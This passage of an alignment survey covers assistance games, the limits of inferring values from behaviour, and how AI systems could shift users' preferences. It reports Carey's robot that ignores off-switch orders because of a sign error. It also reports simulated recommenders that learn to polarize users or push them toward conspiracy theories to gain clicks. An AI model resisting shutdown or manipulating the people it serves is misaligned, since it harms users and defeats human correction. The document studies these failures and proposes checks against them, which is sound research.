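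The same idea applies to a video app. Suppose its designer rewards minutes watched after testing the app on a library of cooking lessons, where people watched the most useful ones longest. Her rule is equally consistent with wanting useful videos and wanting long viewing. When outrage videos arrive that people watch for a long time but don't find useful, the app should favor videos that do well on both measures, or ask her which she meant.

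Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The method fails if none of the candidates is close to the engineer's true aim.

### Larger problems

Researchers now call the cooperative games above "assistance games". Until recently they had solved only tiny ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help.

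A standard reinforcement learning method barely managed this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it removed similar blocks after they broke one or two misplaced ones.

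The project also tested how well the noisy-choice rule describes people. A simulated builder based on an approximation of the rule predicted real participants' actions very badly. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Builders that imitated recorded human play predicted actions much better but worked too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants by combining imitation with planning. The researchers had a clear target they could check, the blueprint, and did not have to consider whether the house was worth building.

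Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar method for chatbots, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. This requires a realistic simulated user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that ordinary chatbots play the user poorly, and that assistants perform worse with a more realistic model trained on real users' messages. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds people's own reports of why they sent each message, which conversation logs usually omit. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that also rate each reply as real people would. If their ratings closely match real ones, they will presumably also approve of the misleading replies that real users approve of.

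*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the two players earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. But the human also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which few users would do. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but the guarantee assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect them, so it doesn't address whether such a learner could gain by influencing people.

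### Why behavior can't separate values from mistakes

A more basic problem, which better algorithms won't remove, is that people with different values can behave the same way. Suppose Ben values the outrage video at 1 and the lesson at 0, and feels no temptation. Cara values the lesson at 1 and the outrage video at 0, but feels a temptation worth 2 toward the outrage video. With $\beta$ at 1, both click on the outrage video 73% of the time, so we can't distinguish their values by collecting more clicks.

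*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects them. Someone who always picks outrage might value outrage and choose well, value lessons and always choose wrongly, or value nothing and click out of habit. All three explanations remain possible even if the system knows what she would do in every situation.

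Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help us infer someone's values from their behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. If we take a sensible account of someone's values and mistakes and reverse both, the new account predicts the same behavior, and its program is barely longer. The habit explanation is even shorter, or close to it, because it consists of little more than the behavior itself. A sensible account also needs details about each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that this makes sensible accounts longer than the absurd ones.

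A designer therefore needs what they call "normative assumptions" about which values are likely or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. For Ben and Cara, the designer might assume that temptation affects only immediate choices. If she asks them on Monday what they want to watch on Tuesday, Ben will choose outrage 73% of the time and Cara the lesson 73% of the time. But someone who thought that people plan too virtuously and that their impulses are wiser could interpret the same answers differently.

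Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behavior. The system still needs an assumption about when people are sincere and know what they want. Some assumptions are much more reasonable than others, so inference isn't hopeless. Nobody seriously thinks that chess players want to lose, for example. But the designer has to defend part of her model on grounds other than its fit to the data. On the satisfaction view, she must decide which of Cara's motives count as preferences, and on the evidential view she must also decide how those preferences relate to what is good for Cara.

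### When a wrong model overrides a valid correction

If the designer models a person incorrectly, the system may ignore that person when she is right. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. If the robot's model of the human is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by inferring her preferences than by always obeying, because it learns to recognize those mistakes.

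This can reverse when the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a shopping assistant assumes people want only cheap, tasty food. A customer with a nut allergy keeps ordering cookies that are plainer and more expensive than the almond ones. The assistant's model has no feature for allergies, so it treats her orders as mistakes and sends the almond cookies. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

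A wrong value of $\beta$ can be less serious. A robot that acts on the single reward function that best fits the orders makes the same choices whatever $\beta$ it assumes, because changing $\beta$ only rescales its estimate. A robot that averages over all possible reward functions does best if its model is right, but a wrong $\beta$ can change its choices.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that learns the right thing from a correction and still ignores it. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that when the risky action is harmful, the robot assigns it +54 instead of −50. In the 5% of cases where the action is harmful and the robot has the error, it goes ahead and loses 50, which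 contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff. Since no action earns more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she orders.

An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help. An order to stop may lead the robot to infer that this is the −50 case, but the sign error makes that a reason to continue. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action, which earns 1 when the robot works properly, and stopping the robot when it doesn't. But if there is a route on which nobody can press the switch, the faulty robot takes it.

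This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are sound. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and the mistake may be in the model that was supposed to make the robot defer. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, but leaves open how to build one.

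### Warning signs

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. For any single order, some reward function almost always makes that order the best choice, so a robot using the best-fitting function should be willing to follow it. The robot can start with a trial period in which it obeys every order and records whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something the human cares about, and it should keep obeying. The shopping assistant would fail this test as soon as the customer chose the plainer, more expensive cookies. In simulations with a ten-order trial, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

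Carey describes a fault that this test would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it selects either. The robot would appear to predict every order perfectly while doing the wrong thing indefinitely. The designer therefore has to check what the robot does as well as what it predicts.

Another warning sign is that a conclusion depends heavily on one debatable assumption. The user who chose outrage seven times and the lesson three times seems to value outrage under one model and lessons under the other. A designer can run the same data through several reasonable models and have the system ask the user when the results conflict. She should also worry if the system is nearly certain on the basis of clicks but predicts survey answers badly. A model that gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that Alice values outrage should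 be able to predict what she asks for on Sunday.

The designer can also look for situations like the one in the block task, where the person has no way to get what she wants. To find them, the designer can give a simulated user each possible target in turn and check whether any response the user could make would lead the system to serve that target.

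## Deciding which evaluation counts when a person changes

Methods for inferring preferences usually assume that those preferences are fixed. But people change, and sometimes the system changes them. Even if an assistant inferred exactly what Alice wanted in January and what she wanted in June, it would still need a rule for what to do when the two conflict. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that developers often rely on a single snapshot of people's preferences and overlook how they shift.

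### A reward function that the system can alter

Carroll and colleagues, who devised the Alice example, built a model of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores every step. In their model, the person is in some "cognitive state" $\theta$ at each step, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the next situation and the person's next state, which follow with probability

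$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

The model assumes that the designer knows all these reward functions and how each action changes the person. No real designer knows all this, but the problems below arise even under this assumption, so more data wouldn't solve them.

If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designer can use it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no such policy exists.

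A recommender can push conspiracy theories on Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he keeps his original views or returns to them. Each push scores −100 by his original evaluation and +100 by the evaluation he has as a conspiracy theorist. In an example that the paper's appendix describes as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores +10 a step by the original evaluation and −100 by the new one.

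| Steps | Always pushing, by the evaluation Bob has at each step | Always pushing, by his original evaluation | Doing nothing, by either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 30 |

After two steps, pushing has a total of 0, and doing nothing is still ahead. After three, pushing leads by 100 to 30. A recommender that adds up Bob's evaluations at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. (One of the paper's appendix tables lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which is inconsistent with these numbers.) The same three pushes are worth -300 by his original evaluation and 300 by his new one. Doing nothing would have been worth -300 by his new evaluation.

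Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. If his AI assistant motivates him to, he will find that he dislikes the life of a poet, and his new evaluation will give each further step of it −10. Unlike the recommender that changes Bob against his wishes, Derek's assistant would be giving him what he wants, though he would stop wanting it once he had it.

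### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of turning these conflicting evaluations into one objective. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every one of its best policies makes people's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ means $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, the score step $t$ gets under evaluation $\theta$. Bob starts with his original views and Derek starts with his ambition.

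| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Pushes him, given three or more steps | Leaves him alone |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Pushes him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$, for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
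| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$, for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| Natural-shift | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\text{doing nothing})\,r_\theta(t)$ | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, if $\theta$ develops as it would have anyway | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Unanimous | No single total; the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every $\theta$ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

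The real-time objective scores each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment. This is appealing because she is the one living through it. Recommenders that maximize clicks over time do roughly this, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Bob's case shows how this objective can reward an AI for changing someone.

It can even favor a change that is worse by every evaluation. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing scores 5 by the person's original evaluation and influencing her scores 0. By her new evaluation, the scores are 25 and 20, so doing nothing is better by 5 either way. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because both options score higher by her new evaluation.

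Adding up Bob's scores makes sense only if they are on a common scale, and nobody knows how to check that. We might argue that −100 understates how bad it was for him to lose his old views. If he had scored the first push at −10,000, the recommender would have needed a much longer horizon for later gains to outweigh it. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his scores too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

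Under the final objective, everything that came before is judged by the person's preferences at the end. People often see more clearly in hindsight, but this rule ignores what changed their view. In Bob's case, even a single push scores well, because the Bob who looks back on it is already a conspiracy theorist. In Derek's case, the assistant's best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then let him stop, so that he regains his old ambition in time to approve of the years he disliked. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles this objective if each word counts as a step, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

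A myopic system judges only the next step, using the person's current evaluation, so it can't plan to benefit from changing her. It can still change her by accident. Starting as a poet scores highly under Derek's current ambition, and the system doesn't consider what follows. Similarly, a myopic recommender will serve clickbait that gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead prevents some kinds of influence but makes others worthwhile for the system.

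The initial objective uses the person's first evaluation throughout. Her later evaluations never enter the total, but the assistant can still have a reason to change her if her first evaluation favors a life that will change her. Derek's does, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes.

A designer who thinks one evaluation is right, such as what Derek would want if he were fully informed, can use it at every step. Coherent extrapolated volition is one such proposal. Carroll and colleagues have no problem with this privileged objective if the chosen evaluation leads to good behavior, but someone has to choose it. If the designer chooses Derek's ambition, Derek again ends up an unhappy poet.

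The natural-shift objective scores each step using the evaluations the person would probably have had by then without the system. This allows people to outgrow their old preferences, but it doesn't reward the system for helping them improve faster or further than they would have alone. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone.

The constrained real-time objective forbids any policy that makes people's evaluations develop differently than they would have without the system. That rules out all influence on those evaluations, including the kind people seek from a tutor or therapist.

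The unanimous objective permits a system to influence a person if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every evaluation the person could come to have. It then excludes any permitted policy if another is better by at least one of these evaluations and no worse by the others. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. She would prefer whichever career she ended up in, but staying undecided is worst by every evaluation she could come to have, so the system may encourage either career. If both careers were worse than staying undecided by even one of these evaluations, the system would have to leave her undecided.

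### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function. Under the initial objective, the recommender keeps showing him conspiracy videos. If he somehow returns to his earlier views, it pushes him back, because it still optimizes the reward function learned when he was a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his reward function every few months may not help, since a Bob who has never stopped watching the videos will just repeat that he likes them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose developers record that a patient endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

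Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a milder version across a whole population. Each person has an assistant that keeps a record of the person's values. The record lags behind changes in those values, and the assistant's influence pulls the person's values back toward the record. The world also changes, and people learn from experience which values suit it.

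Invented rates for one person and one value illustrate the effect. Suppose her circumstances change, and at each step she closes 10% of the remaining gap between her old value and the one that now suits her. Without an assistant, she is 65% of the way there after ten steps. Now suppose an assistant also pulls her 40% of the way back toward its record of her value at each step, and updates that record by 10% of its distance from her. After ten steps, she has gone only 28% of the way.

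In this model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if neither fits the world anymore. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They conclude that a fixed strength of alignment can stop people from adapting, and that systems should adjust over time. The model assumes that assistants pull people toward their past values, so it can't show that real assistants do, but it shows how an assistant could stop someone from adapting just by being faithful to an old record of her values.

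### Whether every option fails

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too cautious. For six of them, the examples show that the best policy under the objective can be one many people would find objectionable. The examples don't show how often this would happen, because they are tiny and the researchers chose the scores themselves.

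The verdict on Derek is also debatable. He wants to write poetry even if it makes him less happy, much as Freud preferred thinking in torment to comfortable confusion, and someone who admires that choice may want the assistant to help him. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Derek alone, because clickbait is also a problem for the initial, myopic and natural-shift objectives. A user rates it highly before she learns how disappointing it is, so a system that always goes by her first evaluation will keep showing it to her after she has learned.

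Carroll and colleagues have a different objection to the constrained and unanimous objectives, which is only that they would usually recommend doing nothing. The appendix rates the best policy under each objective in five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and it never rates the policy from either of these two as undesirable. Small examples can't show how useful a real system could be under either objective. A program that teaches touch-typing might do very well, because hardly anyone would come to regret being able to type.

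Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that the unanimous rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. That is plausible for an assistant that someone uses for everything over many years, because her values could change in many different ways and a single unfavorable evaluation is enough to rule out a policy. The designer also has to decide what counts as inaction. A video app, for example, has to show something, and researchers have variously compared recommenders with a chronological feed, with random videos and with having no app at all.

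Unanimity also ignores how the system influences someone. In one of the five examples, a man drinks less water than he means to, and the AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The unanimous rule allows the AI to give him a moderate scare, and Carroll and colleagues mark this as hard to assess.

Their most general argument applies to other objectives too. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, but she doesn't want the nudge now. Once she is energized, she will want such nudges, including at times when she is tired. Bob's score for doing nothing comes from this example, and all the other numbers match his too. An objective that depends only on the numbers must therefore treat Diana's energized self and Bob the conspiracy theorist alike. Yet many people would side with Diana's energized self and Bob's original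 self.

This shows that the scores aren't enough. An objective might still work, because the two cases look identical only when the model leaves out how they differ. If the model recorded that Diana had signed up for a trainer and that Bob's videos were full of falsehoods, an objective could treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but think collecting everything relevant would be very hard.

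### Weighing past and future selves

Philosophers and economists had already met this problem in debates about "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects judge themselves better off afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Richard Pettigrew discusses an objection that the philosopher L. A. Paul raised with Sunstein. Some choices lead to what Paul calls a transformative experience, which changes what a person values. If a government nudges a contentedly childless woman into adopting, she may love the child and be glad of the nudge, but only because adopting changed her values. Like the final objective, Thaler and Sunstein's test counts only her judgment after the change.

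Pettigrew has a counterexample to an obvious repair, asking the person both before and afterwards, which is close to the unanimous objective. A man considering adoption values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. These values will stay the same if he doesn't adopt, but fall to 12 and 8 if he does. He would prefer to be a parent at every point, whatever he did, so a nudge toward adoption passes this test. But the nudge would move him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12, and Pettigrew thinks it would be illegitimate.

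Pettigrew answers that the present self chooses on behalf of all the selves who make up a person's life, and should use a weighted average of their values. If the man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120. A nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favor it both before and after the nudge.

Pettigrew disagrees with Carroll and colleagues about more than the arithmetic. In their example of the person who becomes easier to please, every evaluation ranks doing nothing above influence, but the total is higher with influence. They side with the evaluations out of respect for her autonomy. In Pettigrew's example, every evaluation ranks adoption higher, but adoption lowers the average, and he sides with the average. His argument requires the man's scores of 12 and 120 to be on the same scale. If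 the man merely became a harsher judge, the fall from 120 to 12 might not mean that his life was worse. On the evidential view, a designer could check his low score against other signs of how he is doing.

Weighting each self's evaluation can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's even though their scores match. Suppose a whole life lasts three steps. If Bob gives his original self three quarters of the weight, being pushed scores ¾ × (−300) + ¼ × 300 = −150, compared with 30 for doing nothing. If Diana gives three quarters to her energized self, being nudged scores +150, also compared with 30. With these weights, the recommender should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana.

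The designer still has to find out a person's weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say and at their past choices, but admits that many people have never set any weights. For those people, he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have set weights that favor it. Otherwise a powerful actor could shape people's goals for them. His example is a government, though the worry seems to apply to a company whose assistant advises millions of people.

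Weights also offer limited protection against a system that can make a person's future self very enthusiastic about the change. In Pettigrew's version of the case, the reluctant adopter values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12 beforehand, but parenthood at 128 once she has a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, so the government may nudge her under Pettigrew's test. Bob's recommender would also pass if it could make him love conspiracy theories enough to score each push above 340. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but he doesn't list manipulation among the reasons for giving a self less weight.

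Paul is more skeptical. As Carroll and colleagues summarize her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self, and she did not find Pettigrew's solution convincing. If someone can't know what being a parent is like until she is one, her estimate of how she would value it may be little better than a guess. An assistant could help by telling her how other parents feel, but it couldn't tell her which of them she would resemble. This isn't a reason to keep people as they are, and Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul to argue that tying people to their current values may deprive them of the experiences through which values change.

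### What makes influence legitimate

Several proposals instead ask how the change happened, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a rule that people should be influenced only through "evidence, demonstration, well-reasoned argument", and not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues drew a similar distinction when classifying Claude's conversations. They did not classify a conversation as distorting a user's values if she reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the result represented her own values, even if she changed her position. They also excluded cases where the AI helped her articulate values she already held.

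The evidential view explains why it matters how a person came to change. Suppose an honest argument for a change persuades 80% of people when the change would be good for them and 20% when it wouldn't, while flattery and pressure persuade 90% in both cases. If the change had an even chance of being good, someone's approval after the argument raises that chance to 80%, while approval after flattery and pressure leaves it at 50%. The manipulated person may be just as sincere, but she would have been just as likely to approve if the change were bad for her. The contentment of the Alice whose assistant soothed her would also have come whether or not the change was good for her, and the same may be true of Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories.

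A defender of the satisfaction view can reach the same verdict when the manipulation relies on lies, because Bob's preference then isn't informed. But if the system changes what he cares about without telling him anything false, his new preference can still count as informed, so the defender needs a separate rule against manipulation.

Kanwal and Tran argue that systems can't avoid influencing people, because people form preferences partly by choosing, using tools and answering questions. They propose that a system should promote well-being within limits on how it changes people. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. If $D(\theta_t,s_t)$ measures that conflict at each step, the system may use only policies that satisfy

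$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}D(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ lets later conflict count for less and $\varepsilon$ is the most conflict the designer will accept. Another limit is that the person must not reject the whole course of events when she looks back from her final state.

Neither limit would reliably protect Bob. A thoroughly converted conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict, and he will look back on his conversion with approval. Kanwal and Tran also want people's changes to be well grounded in fact and protected from manipulation, and these requirements would have to rule out Bob's videos. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch rather than a finished method.

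A rule that permits only evidence and argument can also be too strict. When Diana is tired, her trainer nags her instead of arguing with her, and this may be just what she signed up for. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent such wishes about being influenced, which philosophers call "meta-preferences". They suggest letting reward functions score the changes themselves. Diana could then give a high score to being nagged into exercise, and Bob could give a very low score to being drawn into conspiracy theories.

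Meta-preferences can change too. A recommender might make Bob a conspiracy theorist and also make him glad that it had. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argued that we can still assess people's welfare as long as their wishes about their preferences don't change along with the preferences themselves. A designer could therefore let Diana withdraw her permission whenever she likes, but have the recommender disregard Bob's if he gives it only after months of conspiracy videos.

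## Checking whether a recommender gains by changing its users

With the scores Carroll and colleagues chose, Bob's recommender got a higher total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The designer of a real recommender has no such scores, so she has to find out whether her system could gain by changing its users, whether training would lead it to do so, and whether its users are changing.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. People tend to find a false story more believable once they have seen it, so showing it may raise their interest in similar stories. Inflammatory articles can also make the audience more predictable without changing anyone's mind, by driving moderate readers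 away. A recommender rewarded for engagement can also gain by changing its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

If engagement rises, the feed may have adapted to its users' tastes or changed them. On the actual-preference version of the satisfaction view, both can count as success. On the evidential view, the extra clicks are much weaker evidence of value if the feed produced the taste behind them.

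Krueger and colleagues also separate having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive to change users is "present" if changing them would raise the system's score, "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" by a learner that does it. Proving that an incentive is present therefore doesn't show that users have changed, since a learner may not pursue it. Users can also change when the system gains nothing from it, so a measured change doesn't prove an incentive.

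### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues describe three ways the horizon affects these incentives. One is that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten videos to draw someone into a conspiracy theory, a system that looks only five videos ahead can't plan for that, though it can still use any influence that works within five.

A longer horizon also gives influence time to pay off, as it did with Bob after three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind. She starts in one of them, a certain action moves her to the other, and she can never go back. Let $\bar r_{\text{changed}}$ be the average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run after changing her, and $\bar r_{\text{unchanged}}$ the best long-run average it can earn if it never does. If, for some positive margin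 $\epsilon$,

$$\bar r_{\text{changed}}-\bar r_{\text{unchanged}}>\epsilon,$$

then every best policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. The system pays the cost of changing her once but collects the gain at every later step. For example, if changing her loses 50 clicks and then brings an extra tenth of a click per video, the change pays for itself after 500 videos.

The theorem doesn't show that changing any real person's tastes would make her more profitable. It also assumes that the change is permanent. If her old tastes would return, the system has to keep influencing her, and the gain must cover that cost too.

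The third effect favors long horizons, because a system that plans further ahead can account for later losses that a short-sighted one ignores. Suppose an ordinary video earns 5 points and clickbait earns 8, but a user who has been misled by clickbait loses trust in the app, so every later video earns at most 2. A system that plans only one video ahead chooses clickbait. Over five videos, starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 points, while five ordinary videos earn 25. A system that plans five videos ahead therefore starts with an ordinary one, and if it makes a new plan after each video, it keeps choosing ordinary ones. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

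This protection fails if users never resent the trick, or if they leave and the system doesn't count the loss.

### When a short-sighted learner plans ahead anyway

A system designed with a short horizon may still act to increase later rewards. Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this. In every round, a learner either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They set the learner to care only about the current round, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is acting to increase its future reward, as a recommender does when it changes a user now to get more clicks later.

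Ordinary training passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though nobody had changed the reward or told them to consider the future. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a high score when the procedure compares learners and copies the best ones.

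Even a single learner could fail. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, a Q-learner set to ignore the future still cooperated in 80–90% of rounds. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimates came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −½. As a result, its estimate for cooperation was about as high as its estimate for defection, or higher.

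Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site whose recommender learns to predict which kind of article each visitor will click on. When a visitor is shown an article at the top of the page, visitors of that type become more interested in its topic. Visitors return more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, each using 20 learners, and compared them with trials without it. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of only one type of visitor.

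The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so the result is about how much a training method can add to it. The extra drift appeared only among learners more than 60% accurate. Less accurate learners caused less drift with population-based training than without it. A designer who tests only a weak prototype could therefore miss a problem that appears when the system improves.

One proposed remedy was to keep moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner acts for later gain in one copy, another learner gets the benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behavior in the small tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

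### A recommender that learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that plans ahead. It recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the system shows a partisan user an article from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this much simplified rule on a 2018 study in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

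Suppose each opposing article raises the chance of a click on the user's own side by a tenth (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the system starts with seven right-wing articles, those get only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75% limit. The other 23 articles can then be left-wing and get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

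Q-learning found such a strategy. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it recommended left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist user because it had no way to polarize that user in the simulation. It also polarized users it had not been trained on.

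Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this system with a simpler one that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The simpler system earned similar rewards, so they find it worrying that repeated training still led to the polarizing strategy instead of this safer one. But about a third of the simpler system's first ten articles would have come from the side that a partisan user opposes, so it polarized people too, by accident. Comparing the learned strategy with one that never polarizes anyone would better show how much the system gains by polarizing users.

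The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, because they wanted to know whether that strategy involves polarizing people. Commercial recommenders mostly use neural networks, which may learn a different strategy. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) uses similar simulations to study what happens when designers deliberately reward a recommender for shifting people's political beliefs. Sparr states that the work isn't meant to prove that this happens now or that it is possible with current methods.

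### Predicting the change before release

The designer would prefer to find such strategies before real people encounter them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed training a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it infers how their tastes changed. The designer then tests a new recommender on users simulated by this network and tracks how their tastes change.

To decide which changes in taste are suspicious, the designer lists some "safe shifts" that she has reason to trust. The paper tries two. In one, people keep their initial tastes. In the other, their tastes develop as they would if the app showed them random items, which roughly represents having no recommender. The designer can then estimate how much people would have valued the items they chose if they had each of these sets of tastes. A penalized recommender receives credit for both estimated values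 as well as for engagement.

The researchers tested this on artificial users, whose real tastes they knew. These users drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can gain more by moving users toward those tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
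| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

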